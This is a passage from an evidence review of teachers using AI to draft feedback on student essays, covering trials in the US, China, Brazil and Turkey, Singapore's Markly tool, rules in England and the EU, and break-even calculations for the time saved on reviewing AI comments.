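Surveys cover far more teachers than the trials, but they measure impressions. In June 2026, the polling company YouGov questioned 1,033 teachers for BETT, a British educational technology show. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that half said AI had cut their workload, one in ten said it had added to it, and a third said it had cut their working hours. *Teachers' use of AI soars* (Tes, 2026), published the same day and apparently about the same survey, adds that teachers' enthusiasm for AI is fading fast.

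The sample is large enough that chance should move the figures by only about 3 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the figures cover every use of AI, from quizzes to letters home, so they can't show how much time teachers save on feedback. A "yes" could mean ten minutes a week or five hours. Nobody timed the work, and people are poor at estimating how long a job would have taken another way. The organization that paid for the survey also runs a trade show for companies that sell technology to schools, though the results don't make the products look very good.

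Half of the teachers report less work and a third report fewer hours, so on a rough reading, AI seems to have made the job feel lighter without shortening it for about one teacher in six. These teachers may have filled the time with other work, or they may find editing less tiring than writing. They could reasonably value that, but a school can't schedule it as saved time.

Kenney also reports that many teachers have had no AI training from their school. The Education Endowment Foundation's teachers had a guide, and the university assistants had ready-made instructions. An untrained teacher who has to work out a prompt alone could easily spend more time than either group did.

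### Timing one class set each way

Because there is so little evidence from schools, a teacher's own measurements would be more useful than any of these figures. To make them, the teacher needs a stopwatch and two classes doing the same writing task.

1. Comment on class A's essays in the usual way. For class B, have the model draft the comments, then check and edit them as carefully as you would in a normal week. Use the same word limit for both.
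2. Start the clock before opening the software. Count writing the prompt, finding the rubric, scanning, dealing with error messages and returning the comments.
3. Write down the time after each essay, so that one long interruption doesn't spoil the whole set.
4. In the next lesson, note how many minutes go on explaining the comments to each class.
5. For the next writing task, swap the classes.
6. Ask a colleague to rate ten comments of each kind without knowing which is which. Otherwise a saving might only show that you checked the drafts carelessly.

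A trial gives a fairer estimate of the time AI feedback saves if it records the time spent on the prompt separately from the rest. A teacher who spends 40 minutes on the prompt the first time might spend 5 the next, so counting all 40 in a single trial would understate the time saved, while leaving them out would overstate it.

Small differences won't mean much. If the time per essay varies with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the difference between two sets of 30 essays has a standard error of

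3 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.77 minutes

so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.5 minutes in either direction. That is 45 minutes for a class of 30, most of the hour that the invented teacher saved by reviewing drafts. Swapping the classes and timing a second task cuts the margin to about 1.1 minutes. If four teachers in a department do the same, it falls to about half a minute, which is precise enough to tell a useful saving from none.

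The time saved may vary between teachers, which an average can hide. A teacher who types slowly but reads quickly might save a lot of time by editing drafts, while one who writes comments in shorthand might save none. It would be sensible to time another set in the summer term, when teachers will know the software better and have less patience for checking its output.

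## How to have teachers check AI comments

Checking a model's comments may save a teacher little or no time, so the reason to do it has to be better feedback for the students. A teacher who wanted comments on the bus boycott essays could work like this:

1. Give the model the question, the four sources and the rubric, and take the students' names off the drafts. Rewrite vague criteria first. "Uses evidence" could become "Follows each reason with a fact from one of the four sources".
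2. Have the model draft up to three short comments on each essay. The students don't see them yet.
3. Read the essay and note the one thing this student should work on. Only then open the model's comments, and accept, edit or discard each one.
4. Give students lesson time to revise.
5. Ask a colleague to check a random sample of the comments that went out.

For the paragraph about the bus company's losses, the third step might go as follows. The comments are invented.

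| Model's draft | Decision | What the student reads |
|---|---|---|
| "You explain why the company lost money: most of its passengers stopped riding." | Accept | The same |
| "What could prove your point about money?" | Edit | "Which fact in the timeline could prove your point about money?" |
| "Explain how Rosa Parks's bravery made the company lose money." | Discard, because the sources may not support that link | Nothing |

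### A university trial of checked comments

The best evidence on teacher-reviewed AI feedback comes from a university, not a school. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The assistants had all earned an A or A+ in the course and taken a semester's training in giving feedback. Students wrote two essays that applied economic ideas to real events, and revised each after receiving comments.

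The assistants saw the essay beside the rubric's 35 or so items. For each item, GPT-4o highlighted the sentences that seemed relevant, judged whether the essay met the criterion, and drafted a comment that asked a guiding question without giving away the answer. The assistant could reverse the judgment with one click. The screen showed the model's comment next to one that the instructors had supplied from earlier semesters. The researchers left the box for the final comment empty to discourage assistants from relying on the model too readily.

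For the first essay, the researchers randomly chose which assistants got these suggestions. The others used a matching screen without the suggestions and had the rubric and the old comments in a spreadsheet. The two groups swapped for the second essay.

With the suggestions, students' drafts rose from meeting 47 percent of the rubric to 69 percent. Without them, drafts rose from 50 percent to 67 percent. After adjusting for first drafts and other differences, the researchers put the benefit at 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items, and they report an effect size of 0.50. That looks generous. Scores on the final drafts had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the usual formula gives

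0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 0.29

The 0.50 presumably comes from dividing by a smaller spread, such as the variation left over after the adjustments. Even 0.29 would be a good result, since the other students got comments from a trained person rather than none.

Some of the benefit may have come from the amount of feedback. On first drafts, assistants with suggestions wrote 10.5 comments per essay for the first assignment and 15.1 for the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 from assistants without them. The scoring may also have favored the group with suggestions, because GPT-4o scored the essays by the same process that had produced the suggestions. A student could therefore gain marks by fixing something the model had wrongly flagged.

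The students don't seem to have learned more. On an optional quiz after the final draft, they averaged 59 percent with the suggestions and 56 percent without, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The adjustment also removed any learning that came through better revisions, but that amounted to less than half a percentage point by the researchers' estimates (0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045). The researchers suggest that a single revision gives students too little practice with each idea.

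#### What the assistants changed

The assistants reversed 11.3 percent of the model's judgments on rubric items. The University of Michigan's figure of about 88 percent agreement comes from this, but a judgment stood unless someone changed it, so the figure doesn't show how often the model was right. An expert who scored 60 of the essays separately disagreed with the model on 15.4 percent of items. The higher rate suggests that the assistants missed some mistakes, although a single expert can be wrong too. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the expert only about one percentage point more often than GPT-4o did, so a newer model alone might not have helped much.

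Clearer criteria probably helped. On first drafts, assistants reversed 4.7 judgments per essay for the first assignment and only 0.7 for the second. Lu and colleagues give much of the credit to work on the rubric. For example, one item asked students to explain why a public good has free-riders, and the new version specified that free-riders benefit without paying. Corrections can also fall because reviewers get careless, but that is less likely here because different assistants used the suggestions for each assignment.

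Students' revisions were about half a percentage point better for each of the model's critical comments that their assistant had adopted. Assistants typically adopted about four on a first draft, which would add 2 percentage points. But the comments may not have caused all of this improvement, because the assistants chose how many to adopt, and essays with easily fixed faults may have received more comments and improved more anyway.

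They edited about 18 percent of the suggested comments they adopted. Their edits are a decent guide to what a schoolteacher should look for:

- They said where in the essay the problem was.
- They explained why a nearly right answer fell short, which the model's general questions often didn't.
- They cut explanations that a busy student would skip.
- When a student had misunderstood a basic idea, they replaced several small comments with one about that idea.

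The last of these is hard to do without reading the whole essay.

No group received the model's comments unchecked, so the trial didn't measure how much the checking added. Its results may also not apply to schools, because few school essays are marked against 35 criteria that a reader can tick off, and few teachers have researchers who spend months adjusting the software to their rubric. Lu and colleagues expect the system to work less well for writing that depends on style or storytelling, which includes much of what younger pupils write.

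### A study in 120 schools

The evidence from schools comes from a much larger sample but is weaker. In *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 28,977 first drafts and their revisions, a total of 57,954 Chinese-language essays. The 10,195 students, from 120 schools, wrote them between May 2023 and July 2025. The essays were short, at about 15 sentences each.

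A student wrote a draft, and an LLM graded it and suggested improvements. A teacher could then keep, change, remove or add suggestions before the student saw them. The student revised the draft, and both the LLM and the teacher graded the new version.

Teachers' marks rose from 75.17 to 80.34 out of 100, and the model's marks rose by almost the same amount. The revisions also used a wider vocabulary (up 3.3 percent on the researchers' measure) and a wider range of emotions (up 7.7 percent). A wider range of emotions could improve a story, but it would be an odd goal for a science report.

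The data from Wang and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that the system works, because every student got feedback, as in No More Marking's redraft project, and every student revised. The data leave out anyone who ignored the comments and handed in nothing new, and teachers who know they are reading a revision may expect it to be better. The study does show that ordinary schools can run this arrangement for two years, and that marks tend to rise between drafts when they do.

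Strong writers seemed to gain less from making their writing more elaborate. The researchers split the students' drafts into quarters by how varied the language and ideas already were, then checked whether becoming more varied went with higher marks. The link was strongest in the lowest quarter and weakened steadily. It turned negative in the top quarter for variety of sentence structure and for two measures of how ideas spread and shift, so students who added more tended to gain less. The marking scale may explain part of this, since a student who starts on 92 has little room to rise. Still, a teacher might want to delete "add more description" from the comments of a student whose description is already good.

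#### Did the teachers really check?

The study measured teachers' effort by counting the suggestions they added or changed. This count averaged 3.951 when they wrote feedback from scratch and 0.095 when they started from the model's suggestions. If these are averages per essay, teachers made about one substantial change to the model's suggestions for every ten essays.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a nearly 40-fold drop in workload and present it as relief from burnout. But they counted the changes teachers made, not the time teachers spent. A teacher who read every essay carefully and agreed with the model would score zero, the same as one who clicked "approve" without reading. Small rewordings also weren't counted, because the software still treated a suggestion as the model's if the edited version was similar enough. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study whether teachers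 came to rely too much on the model.

The same numbers weaken another finding, that students acted on 92 percent of teachers' suggestions and 85 percent of the model's. Teachers supplied 42 percent of all the suggestions but changed very little when they started from the model's, so most of their suggestions must come from essays where they wrote the feedback themselves, perhaps in different schools or for different tasks. Students may well prefer a teacher's suggestions, but this comparison doesn't show whether a teacher's edits to the model's suggestions make students more likely to act on them.

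### A tool from Singapore's education ministry

Most schools that want teachers to check AI comments have to buy a tool from a company or set up a general chatbot to do the job. Singapore's Ministry of Education has developed its own tool, Markly. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) reports that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use it, and that some secondary schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. Teachers review, edit or reject every suggestion and remain responsible for what they send.

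Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the pilot, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that Markly could copy his style. His students, aged about 15, were on their sixth draft of a social media post two weeks after finishing the first. He said marking six rounds himself would take practically a whole term, but the process takes three weeks with Markly. He has switched off the tool's grades because he wants students to use the comments instead of dwelling on how well they did. He grades the finished work without AI.

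One of his students, Chloe Loh, said that the AI sometimes uses complicated terms, but her teacher knows her weak spots and explains them in a way she understands.

When AI feedback copies a teacher's style, students may trust a false comment as much as one the teacher wrote. Ghazali says the feedback feels to students as if he were talking directly to them. Six drafts each from a class of 30 also give the teacher 180 sets of comments to check in three weeks. The ministry hasn't yet assessed the pilot's results, and one enthusiastic teacher's account in a newspaper article is not a substitute for them.

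### How checking goes wrong

The simplest failure is **approving comments without reading them**, which may go unnoticed because the comments look the same either way. The best place to check for it is the software's log. Reading a 400-word essay takes about two minutes, so a teacher who approves 30 sets of comments in ten minutes can't have read all the essays. A teacher who hasn't changed a comment in three weeks may also have stopped reading, although with good instructions and a clear rubric, the comments may not have needed changes.

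Jisc's remedy of forming a view before seeing the model's comments applies here too, and the FeedbackWriter assistants said they did this by habit. They also found it easier to correct the model when it was too strict than when it missed a problem, because only a false alarm prompts a second look. A department could test its reviewers by planting a few false comments, such as "You haven't given a reason" on an essay that gives two, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would need to keep a list of the planted comments and remove any that the reviewers miss before the feedback goes to students.

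**Too many comments to check** can make careful teachers careless. With FeedbackWriter, the feedback on an essay averaged 286 words. For 110 students, that is 31,460 words, which would take a teacher more than two and a half hours to read at 200 words a minute, not counting the essays. At 40 words a student, the comments would take 22 minutes.

If a teacher edits a third of the comments on the first ten essays and none on the last ten, the last ten students are probably getting unchecked feedback. The best remedy is to limit the model to one comment per essay. Shuffling the essays each time also helps, so that students whose names come late in the alphabet don't always have their comments checked when the teacher is tired. If there are still too many comments, it's better to check half the class's properly this week and the other half's next week than to skim everyone's.

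**Losing touch with the class's writing** takes longer to show. A teacher who reads mainly the model's comments may know that 14 students need more evidence but not how any of them writes. Signs include being surprised by the final essays, having nothing specific to tell a parent, or teaching the next lesson from the textbook because no common problem comes to mind. Each comment can also be accurate without any of them showing that a student has misunderstood the whole question.

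One remedy is for the teacher to comment on five essays from each set without AI. In a class of 30, each student would then get a comment written entirely by the teacher every sixth set. Ghazali grades the finished work himself, which serves the same purpose.

### Checking a sample

A colleague can check a sample of essays to see how many bad comments the reviewer misses. The colleague should choose the essays at random, read each one before its comments, and count only serious errors, such as a false statement about the essay or advice that would make it worse.

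Finding no errors is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a colleague checks 30 comments and finds nothing seriously wrong. As in the test of whether a model catches factual errors, 30 perfect results still leave room for a true error rate of nearly 10 percent. A shortcut gives almost the same answer:

3 / 30 = 10 percent

When a reasonably large sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of comments checked gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate. The limit is 5 percent for 60 comments and 1 percent for 300. If the colleague finds one serious error in 30 comments, the true rate could be as high as 15 percent.

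A school that checks 30 of 110 sets from the same assignment can be slightly more confident, because it has seen more than a quarter of them. But even if it finds no serious errors, about nine of the other 80 students could still have received a seriously wrong comment. Whether that's acceptable depends on the error. Looking for a missing comma when there isn't one wastes a minute of a student's time, which is less serious than building an argument on a false claim about Rosa Parks's flyers.

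A school can combine small samples if it keeps the results. Ten essays from each of six assignments make 60, as long as the model and instructions stay the same. If either changes, the count should start again. The sample should include known numbers of strong and weak essays, because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate among a few students. The check for bias, which compares comments with and without a description of the student, needs its own set of essays.

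### Rules in England and the EU

England's rules depend mostly on whether the work counts toward a qualification. For everyday work, the Department for Education says teachers should use AI only for "low-stakes" marking such as quizzes or homework, and must check the results, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*. Tes reports that the department's materials suggest using AI for "offering feedback on errors" and say teachers should always check its output for accuracy and protect personal data. Taken literally, this rules out sending students comments that no teacher has read, or checking only a sample. The guidance isn't law, but a school that departed from it would have to explain why.

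Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says that using AI alone to award exam marks breaks the regulator's rules, which require human judgment. Ofqual is also concerned about bias, and about students who want to challenge a mark that nobody can explain. It sees more promise in using AI to train markers and check their work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" and applies the ban to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Schools should check the current text, because Ofqual updated its approach to AI in 2026, a change that the e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomes.

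A teacher who follows the five steps above for GCSE or A-level coursework could break the exam boards' joint rules, which counts as malpractice. The rules, JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)* (2026), took effect on 1 September 2026. They let teachers give general advice on a draft and then let the student redraft it. A teacher who gives detailed advice on improving the draft, or detailed feedback on its errors, must record it and either take it into account in the mark or send the record to the examiner. Teachers mustn't provisionally assess the work and then let the student revise it.

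A comment such as "Find a fact in the timeline that shows the loss" would probably count as detailed advice, and the rules make no exception for advice that a model drafted. A teacher who sent such comments on 110 pieces of coursework would have to keep a record for each, but would not need to keep any for practice essays.

The rules on marking coursework have also become stricter. In April 2025, JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) barred teachers from using AI as the "sole marker", and the new wording bars them from using it as the "sole or primary means" of marking. Both versions require a person to review all of the work and decide the mark. City & Guilds, which awards vocational qualifications, also requires assessors to review every submission in full, and says this may reduce the time saved.

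The main law in the EU is the AI Act, which classes software as high-risk if its maker intends schools to use it to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. That clearly covers grading. It could also cover software that judges a draft and tells the student what to do next, even without giving a grade. The Act makes an exception for software that does a narrow or preparatory task or improves something a person has already finished, as long as it doesn't profile people. A tool that only tidies a teacher's own notes would be more likely to qualify than one that writes the comments.

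Schools that use high-risk software must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee it. The software's makers must design it so that those people can stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much. An amendment postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027.

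## When the time saved is worth a weaker comment

Exam rules mostly determine who must judge work that counts toward a qualification. For everyday writing, a school has to decide when a comment worse than a good teacher's is good enough, which depends on what feedback the student would otherwise get.

On Monday, the student who wrote that the bus company lost a lot of money gets this comment from a model (invented here as an example): "What could prove your point about money?" The question is fair, but a good teacher would also have pointed her to the timeline.

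A student who would otherwise get no comments is probably better off with AI feedback. Even GPT-3.5's comments improved revisions slightly in the German trial, and a current model's comments should help at least as much. The main risk is that a false comment makes the student's paragraph worse.

A weaker AI comment may still be better than a teacher's comment that arrives four weeks later, after the class has finished the essay. In *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing*, Steiss and colleagues accept that good feedback is prompt, but they left promptness out of their ratings because ChatGPT would presumably always be quicker. The teachers' higher ratings therefore don't account for any delay in their comments reaching students. When a teacher has 110 students, those comments would often arrive later than ChatGPT's.

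If a good teacher would have commented promptly, the student gets worse feedback when an AI comments instead. Using AI then makes sense only if the teacher does something more useful with the time saved.

### Software with and without human graders in Brazil

A trial in 178 Brazilian public schools tested whether paying people to improve on automated feedback was worth the cost. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) reports on the trial, which involved about 19,000 final-year students in the state of Espírito Santo who were preparing for the ENEM essay. Students must argue a position on a social problem and end by proposing a solution. Official graders award up to 200 points on each of five criteria.

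The researchers randomly assigned 55 schools to get software alone, 55 to get software plus human graders, and 68 to carry on as usual. In 2019, students in the 110 schools with software had five practice essays to write on the platform.

The software predated LLMs. It predicted a score from features of the text, then picked a ready-made comment at random from those written for that score. Students in the software-only schools saw the score and comments as soon as they submitted. In the schools with graders, students immediately saw their spelling errors and a bar roughly indicating the essay's quality, then got a score and comments from a hired grader about three working days later. The company paid graders about US$0.85 an essay. Graders could also use ready-made comments but had to write a general comment themselves.

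Students then wrote two essays without help: the real ENEM essay and a similar one that the researchers arranged. Compared with the schools that had no software, these were the gains in standard deviations:

| Part of the score | Software and graders | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Grammar and structure | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Argument | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| Policy proposal | 0.161 | 0.143 |

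A gain of 0.094 is small. It would put the average student in a school with the software ahead of about 54 percent of students in schools without it. But students made this gain on a new essay, written alone and weeks after their last practice, and few studies of AI feedback have shown that. The gain also closed an estimated 9 percent of the gap between public and private schools.

The graders added an estimated 0.006, which is almost nothing. The standard error is 0.042, however, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.09. At the top of that range, the graders would have nearly doubled the gain. The trial makes a large benefit from graders unlikely but doesn't rule out a useful one.

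The graders may have added little partly because many students never saw their marks. Of the students who submitted the first practice essay, 70 percent came back for the grader's marks, but only half did so after the fifth. Students did value the graders' comments. In schools without software, 44 percent of students called the comments they got very useful. The figure was 6 points higher in schools with graders, but only 1 point higher in schools with software alone.

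#### What the gain consisted of

The gain may have come from practice as much as from comments. Students in the schools without software wrote an average of 4.9 practice essays in the year and got comments on 3.4 of them. The software raised the number of essays by about 1.4 and the number with comments by 1.3. We don't know how much the extra essays would have helped without feedback.

The largest gain was in the policy proposal, which Ferman and colleagues call the most sophisticated skill in the exam. It may also be the easiest to learn from software. The program checked whether an essay contained the expected elements of a proposal, so a student who had left one out could learn to include it. On a personal narrative that students wrote for the researchers, neither kind of school with the software did detectably better than the schools without it. The students seem to have improved at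 ENEM essays rather than at writing in general.

#### What teachers did with their time

In J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by a research network that helped fund the trial, J-PAL writes that teachers shifted their hours from routine work to individual help. The survey of about 270 teachers gives little support for this. These are hours in a typical week:

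| Task | Schools without software | Change with software and graders | Change with software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting essays | 6.05 | −0.47 | −0.27 |
| Helping individual students | 3.14 | −0.71 | −0.35 |
| Preparing classes | 10.19 | −0.71 | +0.07 |
| Working outside school | 6.14 | −1.19 | −0.15 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, and if anything, teachers spent fewer hours helping individual students. The claim that their work moved toward individual discussions rests mainly on what students reported. Students in schools without the software reported discussing an average of 2.3 graded essays individually with their teachers, and those in schools with it reported about 0.8 more. In *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, Ferman, Lima and Riva (2021) also take this as a sign of such a shift.

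But students also had more graded essays to discuss. Dividing the average number of essays discussed by the average number graded gives 62 percent in schools without software, 57 percent with software and graders, and 59 percent with software alone. Teachers seem to have kept discussing about the same share of essays as the number grew. That is still a good result, because the software could easily have replaced those conversations.

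Teachers felt less rushed in schools with human graders, where 9 percent said they had very insufficient time to teach writing, compared with 23 percent in schools without software. Software alone made almost no difference. This result is shaky because more teachers in the schools with graders didn't answer the survey. Still, it would make sense for teachers to feel relief only when another person had taken over the marking.

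J-PAL reports that Espírito Santo has since adopted the software for all its public high schools and that the company's platform now reaches more than a million students. J-PAL also suggests that closer human review may be worth paying for where teachers are less able to judge what AI produces. We can't tell from the trial whether that advice is right, because the graders didn't know the students and their marking was in addition to the class teacher's. A teacher who checks a comment before her own student reads it may add more than those graders did.

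### How good a reviewed comment has to be

Class teachers have no hired graders, so the time spent on review is their own. In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a teacher has 125 essays and takes 10 minutes to read and comment on each, within the 7 to 12 minutes that seemed realistic earlier. With a model drafting the comments, she spends 3 minutes on each essay.

Writing every comment: 125 × 10 = 1,250 minutes, or 20.8 hours

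Reviewing AI drafts: 125 × 3 = 375 minutes, or 6.25 hours

The hours for one round of her own comments would pay for 20.8 / 6.25 ≈ 3.3 rounds of reviewed ones. If every round helps students as much as the first, each reviewed comment needs to be worth only 1 / 3.3, or 30 percent, of a comment she writes herself. In general, the break-even value is the review time divided by the writing time:

*v* = 3 / 10 = 30 percent

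Value here means how much the comment improves the student's writing, which is different from how highly raters score it.

Thirty percent is a low bar, but it depends on assumptions that favor the AI.

**Review may take longer than 3 minutes.** Reading a 400-word essay takes about 2 minutes, which leaves only one minute for judging and editing the comment. If review takes 5 minutes, the reviewed comment has to be worth 50 percent as much as the teacher's own to break even. At 8 minutes, as in the earlier example of a class that writes by hand, it has to be worth 80 percent as much. If review takes as long as writing, the two comments have to be equally good. The university teaching assistants took slightly longer with AI drafts than without, so their reviewed comments would have to be better than the ones they wrote themselves.

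**Students may revise only once.** Extra rounds of feedback then have no value, and the reviewed comment is just a weaker comment that took less time. The teacher has still saved 14.6 hours, or 7 minutes per student, which she could spend on short conversations with students or a better lesson on evidence. Rest is also a reasonable use of the time, since Doyle and colleagues cite research linking one extra hour of marking a week to a larger drop in teachers' wellbeing than four extra hours of teaching.

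**Each round may help less than the one before.** Students get tired of a piece, and the obvious problems go first. If every round is worth half as much as the previous one, 3.3 rounds are worth

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + (1/3 × 1/8) ≈ 1.79

times the first, so the break-even value rises to 1 / 1.79, or 56 percent.

**Some comments mislead.** Suppose one reviewed comment in ten sets a student back as much as a good teacher's comment would help, and the teacher's own comments never do. The other nine then have to make up the loss:

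0.9*v* − 0.1 = 0.30, so *v* ≈ 44 percent

| Assumption | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes to review, every round as useful as the first | 30% |
| 5 minutes to review | 50% |
| 8 minutes to review | 80% |
| 3 minutes, one comment in ten misleads | 44% |
| 3 minutes, each round half as useful as the last | 56% |
| 3 minutes, with misleading comments and shrinking rounds | 73% |
| 10 minutes to review, or students revise only once | 100% |

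The value of an AI comment that a teacher has reviewed is uncertain. GPT-3.5's unchecked comments had 56 to 63 percent of the usual effect of feedback on secondary students' writing (0.19 against 0.30 to 0.34), though the figures come from different studies and the model is old. If they are roughly right, AI comments are good enough when the required quality is low, fall short when it is high, and are very close to break-even when each round of feedback adds half as much as the one before. The time a teacher spends reviewing and the number of times the class will revise could therefore easily decide whether the time saved is worth the weaker comments.

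The break-even value rises if students are more likely to ignore a model's comments than a teacher's, but it doesn't change if they ignore both equally.

The calculation works less well for comments that no teacher checks. If set-up takes a minute an essay, the break-even value is 10 percent, but only because the same hours would cover ten rounds of feedback, and no class will revise an essay ten times. Even three rounds use lessons that could go to reading or a new piece of writing, and the calculation doesn't count students' time.

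### AI comments for early drafts

In *Comparing the quality of human and ChatGPT feedback of students' writing*, Steiss and colleagues recommend AI feedback for early drafts and for situations "where a well-trained educator is unavailable". Reports of their study tend to treat these as the same situation, but a trained teacher may be free to comment on a first draft, and a student may have no one to read a final one.

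The evidence for using AI when no teacher is available is fairly good, because AI comments have worked better than no comments in randomized trials with both school and university students. The case for using AI on early drafts rests on the argument that a teacher can correct bad advice on a later version. Extra rounds of feedback are also possible only while the student can still revise.

However, choosing the right problem to comment on matters most on a first draft, and GPT-3.5 was worst at that. A teacher who is short of time could spend a few minutes naming the problem on the first draft and let a model help with the second. This reverses the usual advice, and nobody seems to have compared the two orders.

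### The case against written comments

Daisy Christodoulou, who leads No More Marking's work on education, thinks the comparison between AI and teachers' comments misses a larger problem with written comments themselves. In No More Marking's *Can ChatGPT give feedback?*, she compares written comments on essays, whether from a person or a chatbot, to a letter that a driving instructor posts a week after silently watching a learner park. Advice during the maneuver would take less effort and do more good.

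Her alternative is whole-class feedback, in which the teacher reads the class's work, writes no individual comments, and replans the next lesson around what the students did well and badly. If 14 students give reasons for the boycott's success without evidence, the next lesson is about finding evidence in the timeline.

AI has softened her view a little. In No More Marking's *but my students like written comments*, she says written comments aren't worth the time teachers spend on them but do no active harm, so a quicker way to produce them could free teachers to plan. Teachers who use the company's software also seem to value planning. According to No More Marking's *What kind of student feedback do teachers think is best?*, the feature they asked for most was a summary of the feedback for a whole year group.

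The analogy is only partly fair to AI. Much of the letter's problem is that it comes a week late, whereas a model can comment while the student is still writing. The letter's vagueness is a better criticism of AI, because a fast comment can be just as vague. The claim that written comments do little good is also too strong as a general rule, since feedback on writing helps on average and AI comments have improved revisions in a controlled trial.

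Christodoulou says whole-class feedback works better than written comments, but she doesn't cite a trial that compares them. Her company could benefit from this claim because it sells assessment software that produces class reports. But it also sells written comments, and her doubts about those are unlikely to help sales.

Her proposal is still a serious alternative to reviewed AI feedback because it takes about the same amount of time. Reading 125 essays at 2 minutes each takes 4.2 hours. Planning a 20-minute response for each of five classes might add 20 minutes a class, for a total of 5.8 hours, against 6.25 for reviewing AI drafts. These minutes are also illustrative. The teacher reads every essay either way. A school could compare the two by giving half its classes reviewed AI comments and the other half a lesson based on the teacher's reading of their essays, then comparing the next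 essay.

### Why a teacher's reading may matter in itself

Some teachers object to AI feedback even if the comments are good. A secondary teacher told Doyle and colleagues that reading students' work lets her tell them she found a piece interesting or liked an example, and that she would lose some of that rapport if a computer read it instead. Another feared an "empty hollow exercise" in which students write with AI and teachers mark with it. Feedback also gives writers a sense of audience, according to Hyland, and students who know a person will read their work have someone to convince.

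No trial has measured what a teacher's reading adds when the comments are the same. In Brazil, essay scores rose just as much in schools where only software commented on the practice essays. But those students still discussed many of the essays with their own teachers, so the result is weak evidence that a human reader adds little.

Even if the objection is right, teachers don't have to write every comment. In the earlier example, reading an essay took 2 minutes and writing the comment took 7, so a teacher could read every essay and let a model draft the comments, adding one line of her own to each, such as "I hadn't thought of the bus company's side of this." Silently approving the drafts wouldn't be enough, because students would have to know that she had read their work. Pretending to have read an essay would presumably do more damage than admitting that only the software had.

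### Delegation that weakens teaching

Teachers may also get worse at the work they hand over. Teachers interviewed by Doyle and colleagues feared that new colleagues would never learn to judge writing. One who taught more than 120 students in Year 7 said she could become quite reliant on a tool that worked well at first. Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* (2026) reports a similar argument about universities, from a paper that calls the time saved a false economy.

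The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Turkey, though it isn't about comments on writing. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*) gave some teachers an AI assistant and left others to teach as usual. The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private middle and high schools for 10 weeks in spring 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The assistant was based on ChatGPT and adapted to the national curriculum. Teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

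Students whose teachers had the assistant were 0.11 standard deviations less motivated, and rated their courses as less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their exam results were no different on average. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, which draws on the full paper, reports that achievement fell by 0.129 and confidence by 0.183 among students of lower-performing teachers. It also reports that the typical conversation with the assistant contained only two requests from the teacher, which suggests that many teachers used its output with little revision.

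Sungu and colleagues didn't observe lessons or study the materials, so nobody knows why motivation fell. Sungu suspects that AI-written materials lose the teacher's own voice, and that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged. That fits the results, but the researchers identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks. Some of these teachers may just have had weaker students, who could be more easily harmed by poor materials whoever teaches them.

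The trial also compared one assistant with whatever the other teachers chose to do. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Barshay's column, notes that those teachers could use other AI tools, so the trial may understate the harm. Sungu, who uses AI in his own university teaching, told Barshay that it's "not a time saver" because he ends up spending as much time improving its output.

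Kirschner, an educational psychologist, argues that choosing examples and anticipating misunderstandings is the core of teaching, so the time a tool saves by removing this thinking isn't worth the loss. He would still let teachers use AI for routine administration, or to suggest ideas that they then judge. When giving feedback, reading the draft and deciding what the student should work on next takes much more thought than typing a polite sentence about it.

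This may help explain why the Brazilian and Turkish results differ. In Brazil, the software commented on practice essays, many of which would not otherwise have been written, and teachers continued to discuss essays with students. In Turkey, the assistant produced materials that teachers would otherwise have made or chosen themselves. The countries, tools and outcomes differ too much for us to be sure. But a school would be safer using AI comments to add feedback than to replace the reading of drafts that teachers already do.

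### Choosing an arrangement for each piece of writing

A teacher doesn't have to treat every student the same way. Of the 125 students in the example, she could write her own comments for the 25 who struggle most and review AI drafts for the other 100:

25 × 10 + 100 × 3 = 550 minutes, or 9.2 hours

That is less than half the 20.8 hours that writing all the comments would take. If she also wrote to a different 20 of the 100 other students each round, at 7 extra minutes each, the total would be 11.5 hours and each of the 100 would get a comment from her every fifth round. She should pick the struggling students from their latest work, not from a list made in September, since a student who has improved may no longer need to be on it.

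When more than one row of the table applies, the rule for graded work takes priority, then the row for a struggling or strong writer, then the row for the draft. A struggling writer's first draft should therefore go to the teacher. Where a school follows the guidance for England that teachers check AI output, "AI feedback" in the first row means "teacher-reviewed AI feedback".

| Situation | Arrangement the evidence favors | Why | How good the evidence is |
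|---|---|---|---|
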